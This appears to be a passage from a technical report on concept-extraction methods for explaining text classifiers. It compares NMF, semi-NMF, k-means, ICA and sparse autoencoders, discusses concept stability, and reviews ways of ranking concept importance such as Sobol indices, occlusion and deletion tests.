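Jourdan and colleagues call COCKATIEL post-hoc and write that it neither compromises the model's accuracy nor requires a new model. This description is accurate for a classifier that already has a suitable ReLU layer, but too generous for RoBERTa. One of their test models, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text in order), did have a ReLU before its output layer.

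If developers add the ReLU before they train the classifier, the explanation describes the model in use. But they then have to plan for the explanation in advance, which loses one of the main advantages of a post-hoc method. If the classifier is already in use, an analyst can only add a ReLU to a copy and fine-tune that, so the explanation describes the copy. Checking that the two models give the same labels would be a sensible minimum, but they could still compute those labels differently.

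Neither paper measures how much the ReLU lowers accuracy. Jourdan and colleagues report 95.2% accuracy on beer reviews for a RoBERTa model with the ReLU, but give no figure for the same model without it. *ConSim* had both versions of DistilBERT and T5 but doesn't report the difference in accuracy. The loss is probably small, since ReLU is a common component and fine-tuning lets the rest of the network adapt to it. The comparison would be easy to run, and worthwhile for anyone who plans to modify a classifier for this purpose.

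### Semi-NMF: non-negative scores, unrestricted directions

*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Chris Ding, Tao Li and Michael Jordan, 2010) describes semi-NMF, which avoids the modification by letting W contain negative numbers. A concept can then lower some neurons' activations and raise others. Semi-NMF keeps U ≥ 0, so a text still can't contain a negative amount of a concept.

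The algorithm again alternates between the two matrices. In the version that Shafran and colleagues use, written in this report's notation, the updates are:

W ← Aᵀ U (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹

U ← U ⊙ √( ([A W]₊ + U [WᵀW]₋) / ([A W]₋ + U [WᵀW]₊) )

The update for W is ordinary least squares, with a small constant λ for numerical stability. In the update for U, [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. This split keeps the ratio non-negative even when A and W contain negative numbers.

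The loss in fit compared with SVD is limited. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) proves that the best error with r concepts is no larger than that of an unconstrained approximation with r − 1. Given ten SVD concepts, we can add an eleventh direction equal to minus their sum. Adding the same number to all eleven of a text's scores then leaves its rebuilt activation unchanged, because the eleventh direction cancels what the others add. A large enough number makes every score non-negative.

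The construction also shows that non-negative scores alone don't guarantee readable directions. It is a valid semi-NMF, but ten of its eleven directions are the SVD contrasts that were hard to read. An algorithm that minimises the error would not usually return this solution, but the constraint allows it.

Semi-NMF also weakens uniqueness, because it does not limit how wide the cone can be. For example, the directions (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3) fit the three original reviews perfectly. The praise-only review then scores 0.75 and 0.25, so it appears to contain some of a concept that mostly represents complaint. Lee and Seung's argument for parts depends on both constraints, and semi-NMF keeps only one.

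Gillis proves that finding the best semi-NMF solution is NP-hard even with a single concept, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For some matrices, no best solution exists. But he also gives an SVD-based algorithm that is exact for a certain class of matrices, and in his experiments it found optimal solutions in many cases.

Semi-NMF appeals to people with an existing classifier mainly because it explains the model without changing it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used it for this reason in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, when they repeated the *ConSim* experiments with ready-made classifiers. Semi-NMF ranked second or third among the decompositions in those experiments.

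### Semi-NMF on language-model activations

Shafran and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on semi-NMF in language models. They applied it to activations from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. These layers expand each token's vector into thousands of neurons, apply a nonlinear function and project the result back. Each row of the matrix therefore represented a token rather than a whole text.

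The researchers extracted between 100 and 400 directions using 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. For the two larger models, they set all but the largest 1% of entries in each direction to zero at every training step. Each concept then involves only a small group of neurons, which makes up for some of what semi-NMF loses by allowing negative entries.

An experiment with GPT-4o-mini tested whether the concepts meant anything. The model described each concept from its highest-scoring inputs, then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the concepts matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The results were similar to or better than those of large public sparse autoencoders, and better than those of small autoencoders trained on the same 200 sentences.

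The separation varied a lot between layers. In Llama, the average log-ratio between fitting and neutral sentences was 2.99 in the first layer, or a typical ratio of about 20. In the last layer it was 0.48, or a ratio of about 1.6. Concept explanations of classifiers usually use activations from near the end of the network, so the weak separation in the last layer is a reason for caution. However, a fine-tuned summary token may behave differently from these token activations.

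To test whether the directions also affect what a model writes, they amplified one at a time while the model continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini then graded how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF did better than the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept. The effects were modest in absolute terms. On a scale from 0 to 2, the combined score for Llama ranged from 0.10 to 0.45, depending on the layer.

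In another experiment, the concepts for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. When the researchers amplified the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large, the scores for all seven day names rose by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered most of the others. So concepts can add up in the activations but have opposing effects on the output, as praise and complaint do in a review classifier.

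The algorithm gave results of similar average quality whether it started from random numbers, an SVD or k-means clusters, but its speed differed. It needed an average of about 3,300 steps from a random start, 2,500 from SVD and 1,500 from k-means, with large variation between layers. The similar averages don't show that the three starts led to the same concepts.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders is less decisive than it looks, because the small autoencoders were hard to train on so little data and it included only a random sample of 100 concepts per layer from the public ones. Shafran and colleagues did not test more than 500 concepts, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited. A classifier with a few labels may need far fewer concepts than a general language model, so scale is probably less of a problem for it.

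Researchers have also begun to use semi-NMF to edit models. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses it in one half of a method for erasing knowledge from language models. This half factorizes each layer's MLP activations separately, finds the directions specific to the unwanted concept, and changes the layer's weights to remove them. The other half edits the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

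## Other decompositions, and the choices common to all of them

SVD and NMF both approximate A by a product U Wᵀ. Fel and colleagues show that k-means clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders all minimize ‖A − U Wᵀ‖² and differ only in the constraints they place on U and W. They call this dictionary learning, a term from signal processing, with the columns of W as the dictionary. Independent component analysis (ICA), which they do not list, also fits this form.

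| Method | Concept scores (U) | Concept directions (W) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | A single 1 per text, zeros elsewhere | Unrestricted |
| PCA | Unrestricted | Length 1, at right angles |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | Non-negative | Unrestricted |
| ICA | As independent of one another as possible | Unrestricted |
| Sparse autoencoder | Output of a small neural network, mostly zeros | Usually length 1 |

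ICA subtracts the mean activation first, as PCA does.

### K-means: one concept per text

K-means repeatedly assigns each activation to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it. The final centres are the columns of W. Every rebuilt activation is therefore an average of real ones, so it is unlikely to be unlike the head's usual inputs.

K-means can give each text only one concept. The three reviews have activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). With two clusters, k-means can group the third review, which has both themes, with either of the others, because it is equally far from both. The squared error is 2.5 either way. If it joins the first review, which has only praise, both have the rebuilt activation (2, 1.5, 1). With head weights of (1, 0, −1), both then get a label score of 1, although the original scores were 2 for the praise-only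 review and 0 for the review with both themes.

A third cluster removes the error, but its concept is "praise and complaint together". Ten themes, each present or absent, have 1,024 combinations, so giving each combination its own cluster becomes impractical.

### ICA: scores that don't predict one another

Two concept scores are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Standard ICA software first uses PCA to reduce the activations to k dimensions, then looks for new directions within them that make the scores as independent as possible. ICA therefore fits the activations exactly as well as PCA does and changes only the directions.

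Suppose we add a fourth review with neither theme and the activation (0, 0, 0). Each combination of praise and complaint now occurs once, so the themes are independent. PCA still returns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), but ICA recovers (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), apart from sign and scale. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so ICA searches for directions whose scores are least like a bell curve. The scores on PCA's directions take three values, with the middle one most common, while the scores on the two themes take only two values, which is further from a bell curve.

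ICA accepts negative activations, and in *ConSim* Poché and colleagues consider it the simplest method to apply when NMF is impossible. But its scores are dense, and because ICA subtracts the mean, a score of zero means an average amount of a concept rather than none. ICA also assumes that concepts are independent, which is questionable for reviews, where complaints about the plot and the script often occur together.

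### Sparse autoencoders: many concepts, few at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the concept scores u from an activation a, then rebuilds the activation from the scores:

u = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W u + b

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero, and the columns of W are the concept directions. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce the reconstruction error. To keep most scores at zero, one common design penalizes the sum of the scores, and another, the TopK SAE, keeps only the K largest scores for each activation.

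SAEs usually have more concepts than the layer has neurons. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, researchers hope that only a few features are active at a time, so a short list of scores can still describe each activation.

SAEs train on small batches, so they can handle hundreds of millions of activations. Scoring a new text takes only one pass through the SAE's encoder. SAEs also fit the activations well. In *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance on the image model DINOv2 and semi-NMF explained 67%, with 2,000 concepts and about 90% of scores equal to zero.

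However, a preference for few or small scores can produce the wrong concepts. If all directions have length 1, the review (2, 2, 2) needs scores of 2.24 on praise and 2.24 on complaint, a total of 4.47. With a third direction for the combination, it needs only a single score of 3.46. The penalty is therefore lower when the method adds this redundant concept and leaves praise and complaint at zero, even though the review contains both. Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe a similar problem in language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A feature for words starting with L may be inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature covers that word.

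Researchers have begun to adapt SAEs to text classifiers. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this purpose. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) train ClassifSAE, an SAE, on one activation per sentence, using 10,000 to 100,000 sentences. They found that some SAE concepts were active on a very large share of sentences and strongly correlated with one another, so they discourage concepts from being active on more than a set share of sentences. They also train a small classifier to reproduce the original model's labels from a subset of the concepts, which pushes concepts relevant to the label into that subset.

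Across seven language models and four datasets, ClassifSAE's concepts were sparser and more coherent than those of four alternatives, including ICA and a plain TopK SAE. They had the second-largest effect on predictions, behind a slower method that optimizes for this effect. One drawback is that the labels now influence which concepts the SAE finds, so a concept may enter the subset because it correlates with the label, even if the original head makes little use of it.

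### A comparison on image classifiers

Fel and colleagues measured PCA, NMF and k-means on three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes and the activations just before the head. They did not include ICA or SAEs in these measurements. The results for one classifier, ResNet50, were:

| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
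| Share of zero scores (higher is sparser) | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The relative error is the size of the reconstruction error compared with the size of the activations. By design, k-means gives one non-zero score in 20, so its share of zeros is 0.95. To measure instability, Fel and colleagues paired each concept with its closest counterpart from another subset of 1,000 images, then compared their directions.

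The last two measures test whether rebuilt activations look like real ones. The distance between distributions is how far the rebuilt activations would have to move, on average, to match the overall distribution of the originals. The distance from real activations measures how close each rebuilt activation is to an original. Both are useful because rebuilt activations can be close to real ones without matching their distribution. K-means, for example, replaces thousands of different activations with 20 centres, each of which is close to real activations.

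Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise. That seems right for these classifiers, because NMF is only slightly less accurate than PCA and is much sparser and more stable. The results on the distribution measure are less clear, as PCA did best on ResNet50 and worst on EfficientNetV2.

These numbers may not carry over to text. Part of PCA's distance from real activations probably comes from negative values, which the ReLU in these classifiers rules out. BERT activations can be negative, so PCA might do better on them.

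### Do the same concepts come back?

If a second run on the same model finds different concepts, it is hard to claim that either set is what the model uses. *Archetypal SAE* tested how much the concepts change when only the random seed changes. Fel and colleagues matched the concepts from different runs and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.54 for the TopK SAE, 0.71 for an SAE with a penalty on its scores, and 0.93 for semi-NMF.

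An average of 0.54 could mean that every concept changes somewhat or that half of them disappear. Paulo and Belrose's results for language models are closer to the second. They counted a concept as shared by two SAEs if matching by encoder weights and matching by concept direction gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 concepts each, shared 42% of them, and two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared 30%. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the concepts in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

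Many unshared concepts had good descriptions, so being easy to interpret is not evidence that another SAE will also find a concept. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their concepts, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's true features.

Later work makes this less worrying. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features account for most of the information needed to rebuild activations and make predictions. Unstable features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Together, though, they span subspaces that recur across runs, and each run divides those subspaces differently. SVD has a similar problem when two singular values are close.

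Archetypal SAEs improve stability by requiring every concept direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, the averages use 32,000 k-means centres, and a relaxed version lets the directions differ slightly from these averages. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.93 and explained 89% of the variance, almost as much as the TopK SAE.

This constraint could also exclude the right concepts. If the only reviews are (4, 3, 2), (2, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 2), every weighted average contains both praise and complaint, and the method might return the same mixed concepts every time. But one of the paper's tests suggests this is not always a problem. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and checked whether single concepts could detect single objects. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was 95% accurate, compared with 83% for semi-NMF, 81% for ICA and the TopK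 SAE, 80% for PCA and 77% for k-means. Subtracting the mean beforehand probably helped, since it removes much of what the collages have in common.

For a review classifier, it is sensible to extract the concepts several times, with different seeds and text samples, and treat those that don't recur as provisional. Most published stability figures come from much larger dictionaries, so a decomposition with 20 concepts may be more stable.

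### Concept cones as a partial check

Since many decompositions fit equally well, Rocchi and colleagues propose comparing them with concepts that people have chosen. They take concept directions from a supervised concept bottleneck model and check whether these directions lie in the SAE's concept cone, meaning that weighting the SAE's concepts by non-negative scores and adding them can produce each direction.

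For example, suppose the supervised direction for praise is (2, 1, 0), and an unsupervised method has found (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). The only way to combine them into (2, 1, 0) is

2/3 · (4, 3, 2) − 1/3 · (2, 3, 4) = (2, 1, 0)

The negative score puts praise outside the cone, even though both sets of directions lie in the same plane. The reverse test succeeds, because (4, 3, 2) is twice the praise direction plus the complaint direction. Both sets rebuild the reviews perfectly, so comparing their reconstruction errors can't show this difference.

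A sufficiently wide cone contains every direction, so Rocchi and colleagues test more than containment. They also check whether a small number of SAE concepts is enough, and measure how closely the directions and scores agree. In their experiments on image models, agreement was best at intermediate levels of sparsity and dictionary size. They treat the human concepts as a partial reference, so an SAE can pass the test while also finding concepts that nobody thought of.

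They describe all unsupervised methods as producing non-negative scores, but PCA and ICA allow scores of either sign. Concepts from PCA and ICA can therefore be combined to produce any direction in a subspace, which makes the cone test much easier to pass.

### How many concepts

The reconstruction error can't determine the number of concepts, k, because the best achievable error never rises when k increases. The classifier's labels can't determine it either. If a classifier has two labels and a linear head, the choice between them depends only on the direction given by the difference between the head's two rows of weights. A single concept along that direction would reproduce every label, but it would only mean "positive rather than negative". We use more concepts to find out what goes into the score along that direction.

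The best evidence on how many concepts to use for text comes from *ConSim*, where Poché and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500. For each method and dataset, they chose the number that best helped a language model predict the classifier's labels using the explanations. This number was often very high. But the explanations included only concepts with more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class, so a decomposition into 500 concepts did not produce an explanation with 500 items.

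This suggests extracting more concepts than one plans to show and then filtering them by importance. The main risk is instability, which Paulo and Belrose found in larger SAEs. Extracting more concepts also takes more computation, and both ICA and NMF timed out on some large runs.

### Which layer

Most studies use the activation just before the head. For images, Fel and colleagues compared the main blocks of ResNet50 and found that the last one generally scored best on their extraction measures. *ConSim* adopted this choice for text, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed text models behave like image models.

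There are other reasons to use the last layer in a text classifier. Jourdan and colleagues point out that factorizing there keeps the attention layers, which mix information between tokens, out of the concept extraction. If the head is linear, one can calculate exactly how each concept affects the label scores. The extreme values that distort PCA in the middle layers of language models also seem to matter less in the last layer.

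Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between SAEs in the earliest and last layers than in the middle ones, and Shafran and colleagues also had weak results with semi-NMF in the last layer. But both groups studied general language models, whose last layers prepare to predict the next token rather than a class.

Classifiers tend to group texts with the same label together in their last layer. With only two labels, much of the difference between "praise for the acting" and "praise for the photography" may be lost there. The occupation classifier in *TaCo* had readable concepts at this layer, but it had to distinguish 28 occupations. For a two-label classifier, it seems worth trying an earlier layer too, especially if the concepts all look like versions of the label.

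### One class at a time, or all together

COCKATIEL factorizes a separate matrix for each class, built from the texts that the classifier assigns to that class. *ConSim* and *TaCo* use one matrix for all classes.

Decomposing a separate matrix for each class lets every concept describe differences within that class. But a theme common to both classes, such as complaints about the plot, can then appear as two slightly different directions with unrelated scales. A shared matrix has one direction for the theme, so an analyst can compare its effect on each label. The same concepts can also explain any review, whatever its predicted label.

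None of these studies directly compares a shared matrix with separate matrices on text. A shared matrix seems the better default for explaining why a review got one label instead of another, and separate matrices for exploring the different reasons behind a single label.

### Whole texts or excerpts

Jourdan and colleagues consider whole texts, sentences of at least six words, and clauses as inputs for COCKATIEL. They use whole texts to capture the overall mood and sentences to get simpler concepts. The minimum length matters for their beer reviews, where many sentences are too short to express a full idea. They rule out inputs of one or two words because these rarely have a clear enough meaning.

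The main argument for excerpts is that they can separate themes that occur together in whole reviews. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that, without further assumptions, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always appear together.

Excerpts also provide more data. Poché and colleagues found some of their datasets too small for satisfactory results, so they split texts at punctuation marks and added the pieces to the datasets. A sentence with one comma became three inputs: the whole sentence and its two parts.

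However, a classifier trained on whole reviews may process a clause differently when it appears alone. The activation for "the two leads are superb" isn't necessarily what that clause contributes to a review that also calls the script a mess. These papers justify their choices with reasoning and examples rather than a controlled comparison. One simple check is to apply directions learned from excerpts to whole reviews and see whether the reconstruction error rises sharply.

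### Trying the options in Interpreto

*INTERPRETO*, a free Python library that Poché and colleagues presented at the ACL 2026 conference, makes it fairly easy to compare these choices. It works with text models from the Hugging Face platform and offers 15 ways to define concepts, including single neurons, k-means, PCA, SVD, ICA, NMF, semi-NMF and several kinds of SAE. It also has three ways to describe concepts and seven evaluation measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and stability.

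For classifiers, Poché and colleagues recommend using the summary token's activation. Users can choose the layer and extract concepts for each class or for all classes together. Small runs take minutes on a consumer graphics card, while large SAEs can take hours.

The library estimates importance from gradients. The 2026 paper lists two useful additions as future work: applying the library's other attribution methods to concepts, and tracing a concept back to the words that raised its score. Anyone who wants to reproduce COCKATIEL in full must therefore write some of the code. Poché and colleagues also warn that no single method is best everywhere, and that when a concept makes no sense, there is no good way to tell whether the classifier, the decomposition or the description is at fault.

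## Ranking concepts by their effect on the prediction

A decomposition finds patterns that rebuild the activations well, whether or not the head uses them. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel and colleagues give the example of grass, which may be prominent in a network's activations for photographs of a St Bernard but unnecessary for recognising the dog. Similarly, a film-review classifier's activations might encode how formal a review is, even though formality has no effect on the predicted label.

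With a linear head, one can calculate each concept's effect exactly. Let wᵢ be the direction of concept i, r the head's weights for the label, and b a constant. The label score for a rebuilt activation is

b + u₁(w₁ · r) + u₂(w₂ · r) + …

Each term after b is one concept's contribution. It is the amount of the concept in the text, uᵢ, times the effect of one unit of it, wᵢ · r. If the concept's direction wᵢ is at right angles to r, the concept contributes nothing, however large uᵢ is.

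With r = (1, 0, −1) and b = 0, the contributions for the three reviews are:

| Concept | Effect per unit | Praise only | Complaint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SVD, (1, 0, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| NMF, (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| NMF, (0, 1, 2) | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

SVD's largest concept has no effect on any label score, even though it accounts for 18 of the 22 units of squared activation. The two decompositions also explain the third review's score of 0 differently. Under NMF, praise adds 2 and complaint subtracts 2, whereas neither SVD concept contributes to the score.

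For a classifier with two labels, a sensible choice for r is the difference between their weights, since only that difference decides the label. Label scores are easier to work with than probabilities because the softmax makes each probability depend on every label's score. For this reason, the Interpreto library from Poché and colleagues uses label scores by default when it highlights words.

### Gradients and removal

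The simplest importance score, used by TCAV, is the gradient ∂g/∂uᵢ, the rate at which the label score changes as the concept score rises. With a linear head, the gradient equals wᵢ · r, so praise has a gradient of 2 even in the review that contains none. The gradient also depends on the arbitrary scale of an NMF concept, because doubling the concept's direction and halving its scores doubles the gradient.

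The TCAV score avoids the scale problem because it uses only the gradient's sign. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the gradient's size instead. For the label "positive", praise gets a TCAV score of 1 and complaint gets 0. SVD's first concept also gets 0, so the score doesn't distinguish a concept that counts against the label from one with no effect.

Multiplying the gradient by the concept score gives uᵢ · ∂g/∂uᵢ. This product stays the same if the concept is rescaled or if the arbitrary sign of an SVD direction is flipped. With a linear head, the product equals the contribution in the table.

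Occlusion sets one concept score to zero and measures how much the label score drops:

g(u Wᵀ) − g(u Wᵀ with uᵢ = 0)

This also equals the contribution if the head is linear. With other heads the two can differ, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while occlusion removes the concept completely. *NeuroFaith* (2025) takes a related approach for text classifiers with predefined concepts. It varies the strength of an intervention on the concept, fits a straight line to the probability of the predicted label, and uses the slope as the concept's importance.

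### Total Sobol indices

Occlusion removes one concept while the others stay in place, so it can miss effects that depend on combinations. Total Sobol indices also capture these effects. They come from sensitivity analysis, which physicists and economists use to find which inputs account for the variation in a system's output. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adapted them to explain classifiers by masking parts of the input. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues applied the masks to concept scores instead.

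The method multiplies each concept score by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the head's output:

Y = g((u ⊙ M) Wᵀ)

The total index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of the output when Mᵢ varies and all the other masks stay fixed, averaged over many settings of those other masks. It measures the expected variance that concept i causes, including through its interactions. Jourdan and colleagues estimate it with the Jansen estimator, which compares pairs of masks that differ only in Mᵢ and takes half the average squared difference between the outputs. This takes fairly little compute because only the head has to run again for each mask.

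For the third review, NMF gives both concepts a score of 1, and therefore

Y = 2M₁ − 2M₂

A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so each term has a variance of 4/12 = 1/3. The total variance is 2/3, so each concept has an index of 0.5.

Under SVD, the same review scores 3.46 on the first concept and 0 on the second. Masking the first concept doesn't change the output because its effect per unit is zero, and masking the second doesn't either because its score is already zero. Y is 0 for every mask, so both indices are undefined (0/0).

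With any linear head, the total Sobol index is the squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. The index therefore loses the sign, so two concepts can both score 0.5 even if one supports the label and the other opposes it. Squaring also exaggerates differences in size. For example, contributions of 4 and 2 become indices of 0.8 and 0.2.

### Importance depends on the chosen directions

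A concept's importance score depends on the decomposition used. SVD and NMF both reconstruct the third review perfectly and use the same head, but only one of them produces any concept that matters to the prediction for that review.

Even with NMF, the ranking can depend on which factorization is used. The altered review (4, 3, 2) had two exact non-negative factorizations, one with contributions of 4 and −2 and the other with a single contribution of 2. The Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2 under the first and 1 and 0 under the second, and both rankings are correct. A ranking therefore can't make up for a poorly chosen set of concepts, and an analyst who finds several equally good decompositions should compare their rankings too.

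An experiment with image classifiers suggests that this matters. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) presents a factorization that uses language to fix the concept scores in advance. Replacing these scores with ones learned by ordinary NMF left accuracy unchanged but lowered the result on a concept-deletion test from 0.902 to 0.507, where higher is better.

### One review or a whole class

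Contributions and occlusion measure a concept's local importance, its effect on the prediction for a single text. Measuring its global importance for a class requires combining these local values, and the obvious ways of combining them can give misleading results.

Averaging works badly when a concept's contributions can have either sign. SVD's second concept contributes 2, −2 and 0 to the label scores of the three reviews, so its average contribution is 0 even though it determines every label score. Averaging the absolute values gives 1.33. This is less of a problem for NMF with a linear head, because its concept scores are never negative, so a concept's contributions to a given label's score never have opposite signs.

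*ConSim* (Poché et al.) instead uses the highest value of gradient times score among the texts that the model assigns to the class, so one unusual review can decide a concept's rank. As written, the formula can also hide concepts that count against the class. If one positive review contains no complaint, the complaint concept gets a global importance of 0, because 0 is higher than any negative contribution.

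Fel and colleagues split a concept's global importance into prevalence, which is how often it is the most important concept in an input, and reliability, which is how accurate the classifier is on those inputs. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. A single average would probably not reveal that this concept is unreliable.

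Local importance is also more useful for explaining errors, since the concepts that usually matter for a class may not be the ones behind a particular mistake. For example, Fel and colleagues found that the classifier had labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel.

### Deletion, insertion and μFidelity

Three common tests check whether a ranking matches the head's behaviour:

- Concept deletion sets the concept scores to zero one by one, starting with the most important, and records the label score each time. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.
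- Concept insertion starts with all scores at zero and restores the most important concepts first. A larger area is better. (The main text by Fel and colleagues describes the opposite order, but their proof restores the most important first.)
- μFidelity removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size. It is the correlation between the total importance of each set and the drop in the label score when that set is removed.

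Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the concepts, while μFidelity also depends on the sizes of the importance scores. All three work on the rebuilt activation, so a ranking can do well even if the decomposition has lost information that the head uses. Conversely, measures of the whole decomposition's fidelity can miss a bad ranking. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and two existing measures did not change because neither uses those scores.

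CRAFT (Fel et al.) used deletion and insertion to compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images, and the Sobol ranking did better on both tests. CRAFT argues that gradients are noisy, especially far from the output, but this can't explain an advantage at a layer followed by a linear head, where the gradient is constant. A more likely reason there is that TCAV ignores how much of each concept an image contains. On film reviews, COCKATIEL's Sobol ranking also beat random and reversed orders, though these are weak baselines.

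Deletion and insertion can give conflicting results when concepts duplicate one another. *FACE* (2025) reports that, on a face dataset with four classes, restoring a few key concepts often recovered accuracy, but removing them did not always disrupt the predictions.

### Why four methods are optimal with a linear head

When the decomposition is at the penultimate layer, the head is linear. Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times score, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are then all optimal on deletion, insertion and μFidelity.

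Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the text's actual concept scores, then multiplies the average by those scores. RISE applies random masks and averages the label score over the masks that leave concept i fully in place.

The proofs depend on additivity. With a linear head, removing a set of concepts lowers the label score by the sum of their contributions, and no contribution changes when other concepts are removed. Removing the three concepts with the largest contributions therefore lowers the score as much as removing any three can. The same is true for any other number of concepts, so any method that orders concepts by contribution is optimal on deletion. The argument for insertion is the same in reverse.

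Gradient times score, integrated gradients and occlusion all equal the contribution. RISE gives half the contribution, plus a constant that is the same for every concept. RISE therefore ranks the concepts in the same order and has a correlation of exactly 1 on μFidelity, the maximum.

The plain gradient isn't on the list because it leaves out the concept score. Sobol indices aren't on it because they lose the sign of each contribution. In the third review, praise and complaint both have a Sobol index of 0.5, but deleting praise first lowers the label score from 0 to −2, while deleting complaint first raises it to 2. If all contributions are positive, Sobol indices give the optimal order for deletion and insertion, but not generally a perfect correlation on μFidelity.

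COCKATIEL's head for RoBERTa is a single linear layer, so Jourdan and colleagues could have calculated exact, signed contributions instead of estimating Sobol indices. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues cite the theorem to justify using gradient times score. They say they split DistilBERT at the penultimate layer, but they also describe the encoder's output as the summary token. The standard DistilBERT classifier has a hidden layer with a ReLU between that token and the label scores, so the theorem applies only if they split the model after this layer.

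The theorems help in choosing a method, but they aren't independent evidence that an explanation is right. With a linear head, the tests measure contributions, so ranking by contribution necessarily scores best. Both factorizations of the review (4, 3, 2) have optimal rankings, even though they explain the review differently.

### What changes with a hidden layer

A hidden layer can make one concept's effect depend on another. Suppose a review praises the acting, the photography and the music, with a score of 1 on each concept. The head's output is

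min(1, acting + photography) + 0.3 · music

A head with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can compute this. Praise for the acting or the photography is enough on its own, and having both adds nothing. The review's label score is 1.3, and the methods give these importances:

| Method | Acting | Photography | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times score | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
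| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Occlusion gives the acting and the photography no importance because each makes up for the other's removal. The Sobol indices are higher because some masks weaken both concepts at once. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the variance from the interaction between the two concepts.

No ranking can now be best at every step of the deletion test. The best single concept to remove is music, which lowers the score to 1.0, but the best pair is acting and photography, which lowers it to 0.3. An order that starts with music can't have removed that pair after two steps, so the theorems' argument fails.

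It seems sensible to compare at least two methods for heads like this. If a concept has a high Sobol index but occluding it has little effect, another concept can probably substitute for it, which is worth reporting. Splitting the classifier after its last hidden layer avoids the problem, but then the explanation no longer covers what that layer does. Fel and colleagues found that importance estimates on ResNet50 generally did better on all three tests when the decomposed layer was closer to the output.

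### Activations that the model never produces

Masking and deletion both give the head artificial activations. Removing SVD's first concept from the praise-only review (2, 1, 0) leaves (1, 0, −1), which a layer ending in a ReLU could never produce. NMF avoids negative values, but its masked activations can still be unrealistic. For example, if reviews always praise the acting and photography together, masking one of these concepts leaves a combination that no real review has.

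Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests partly because a highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, so its output there may reveal little about its normal behaviour. This objection is serious for heads with hidden layers, and for tests that grey out parts of an image and rerun the whole network. It is weaker for a linear head, which applies the same weights to every input.

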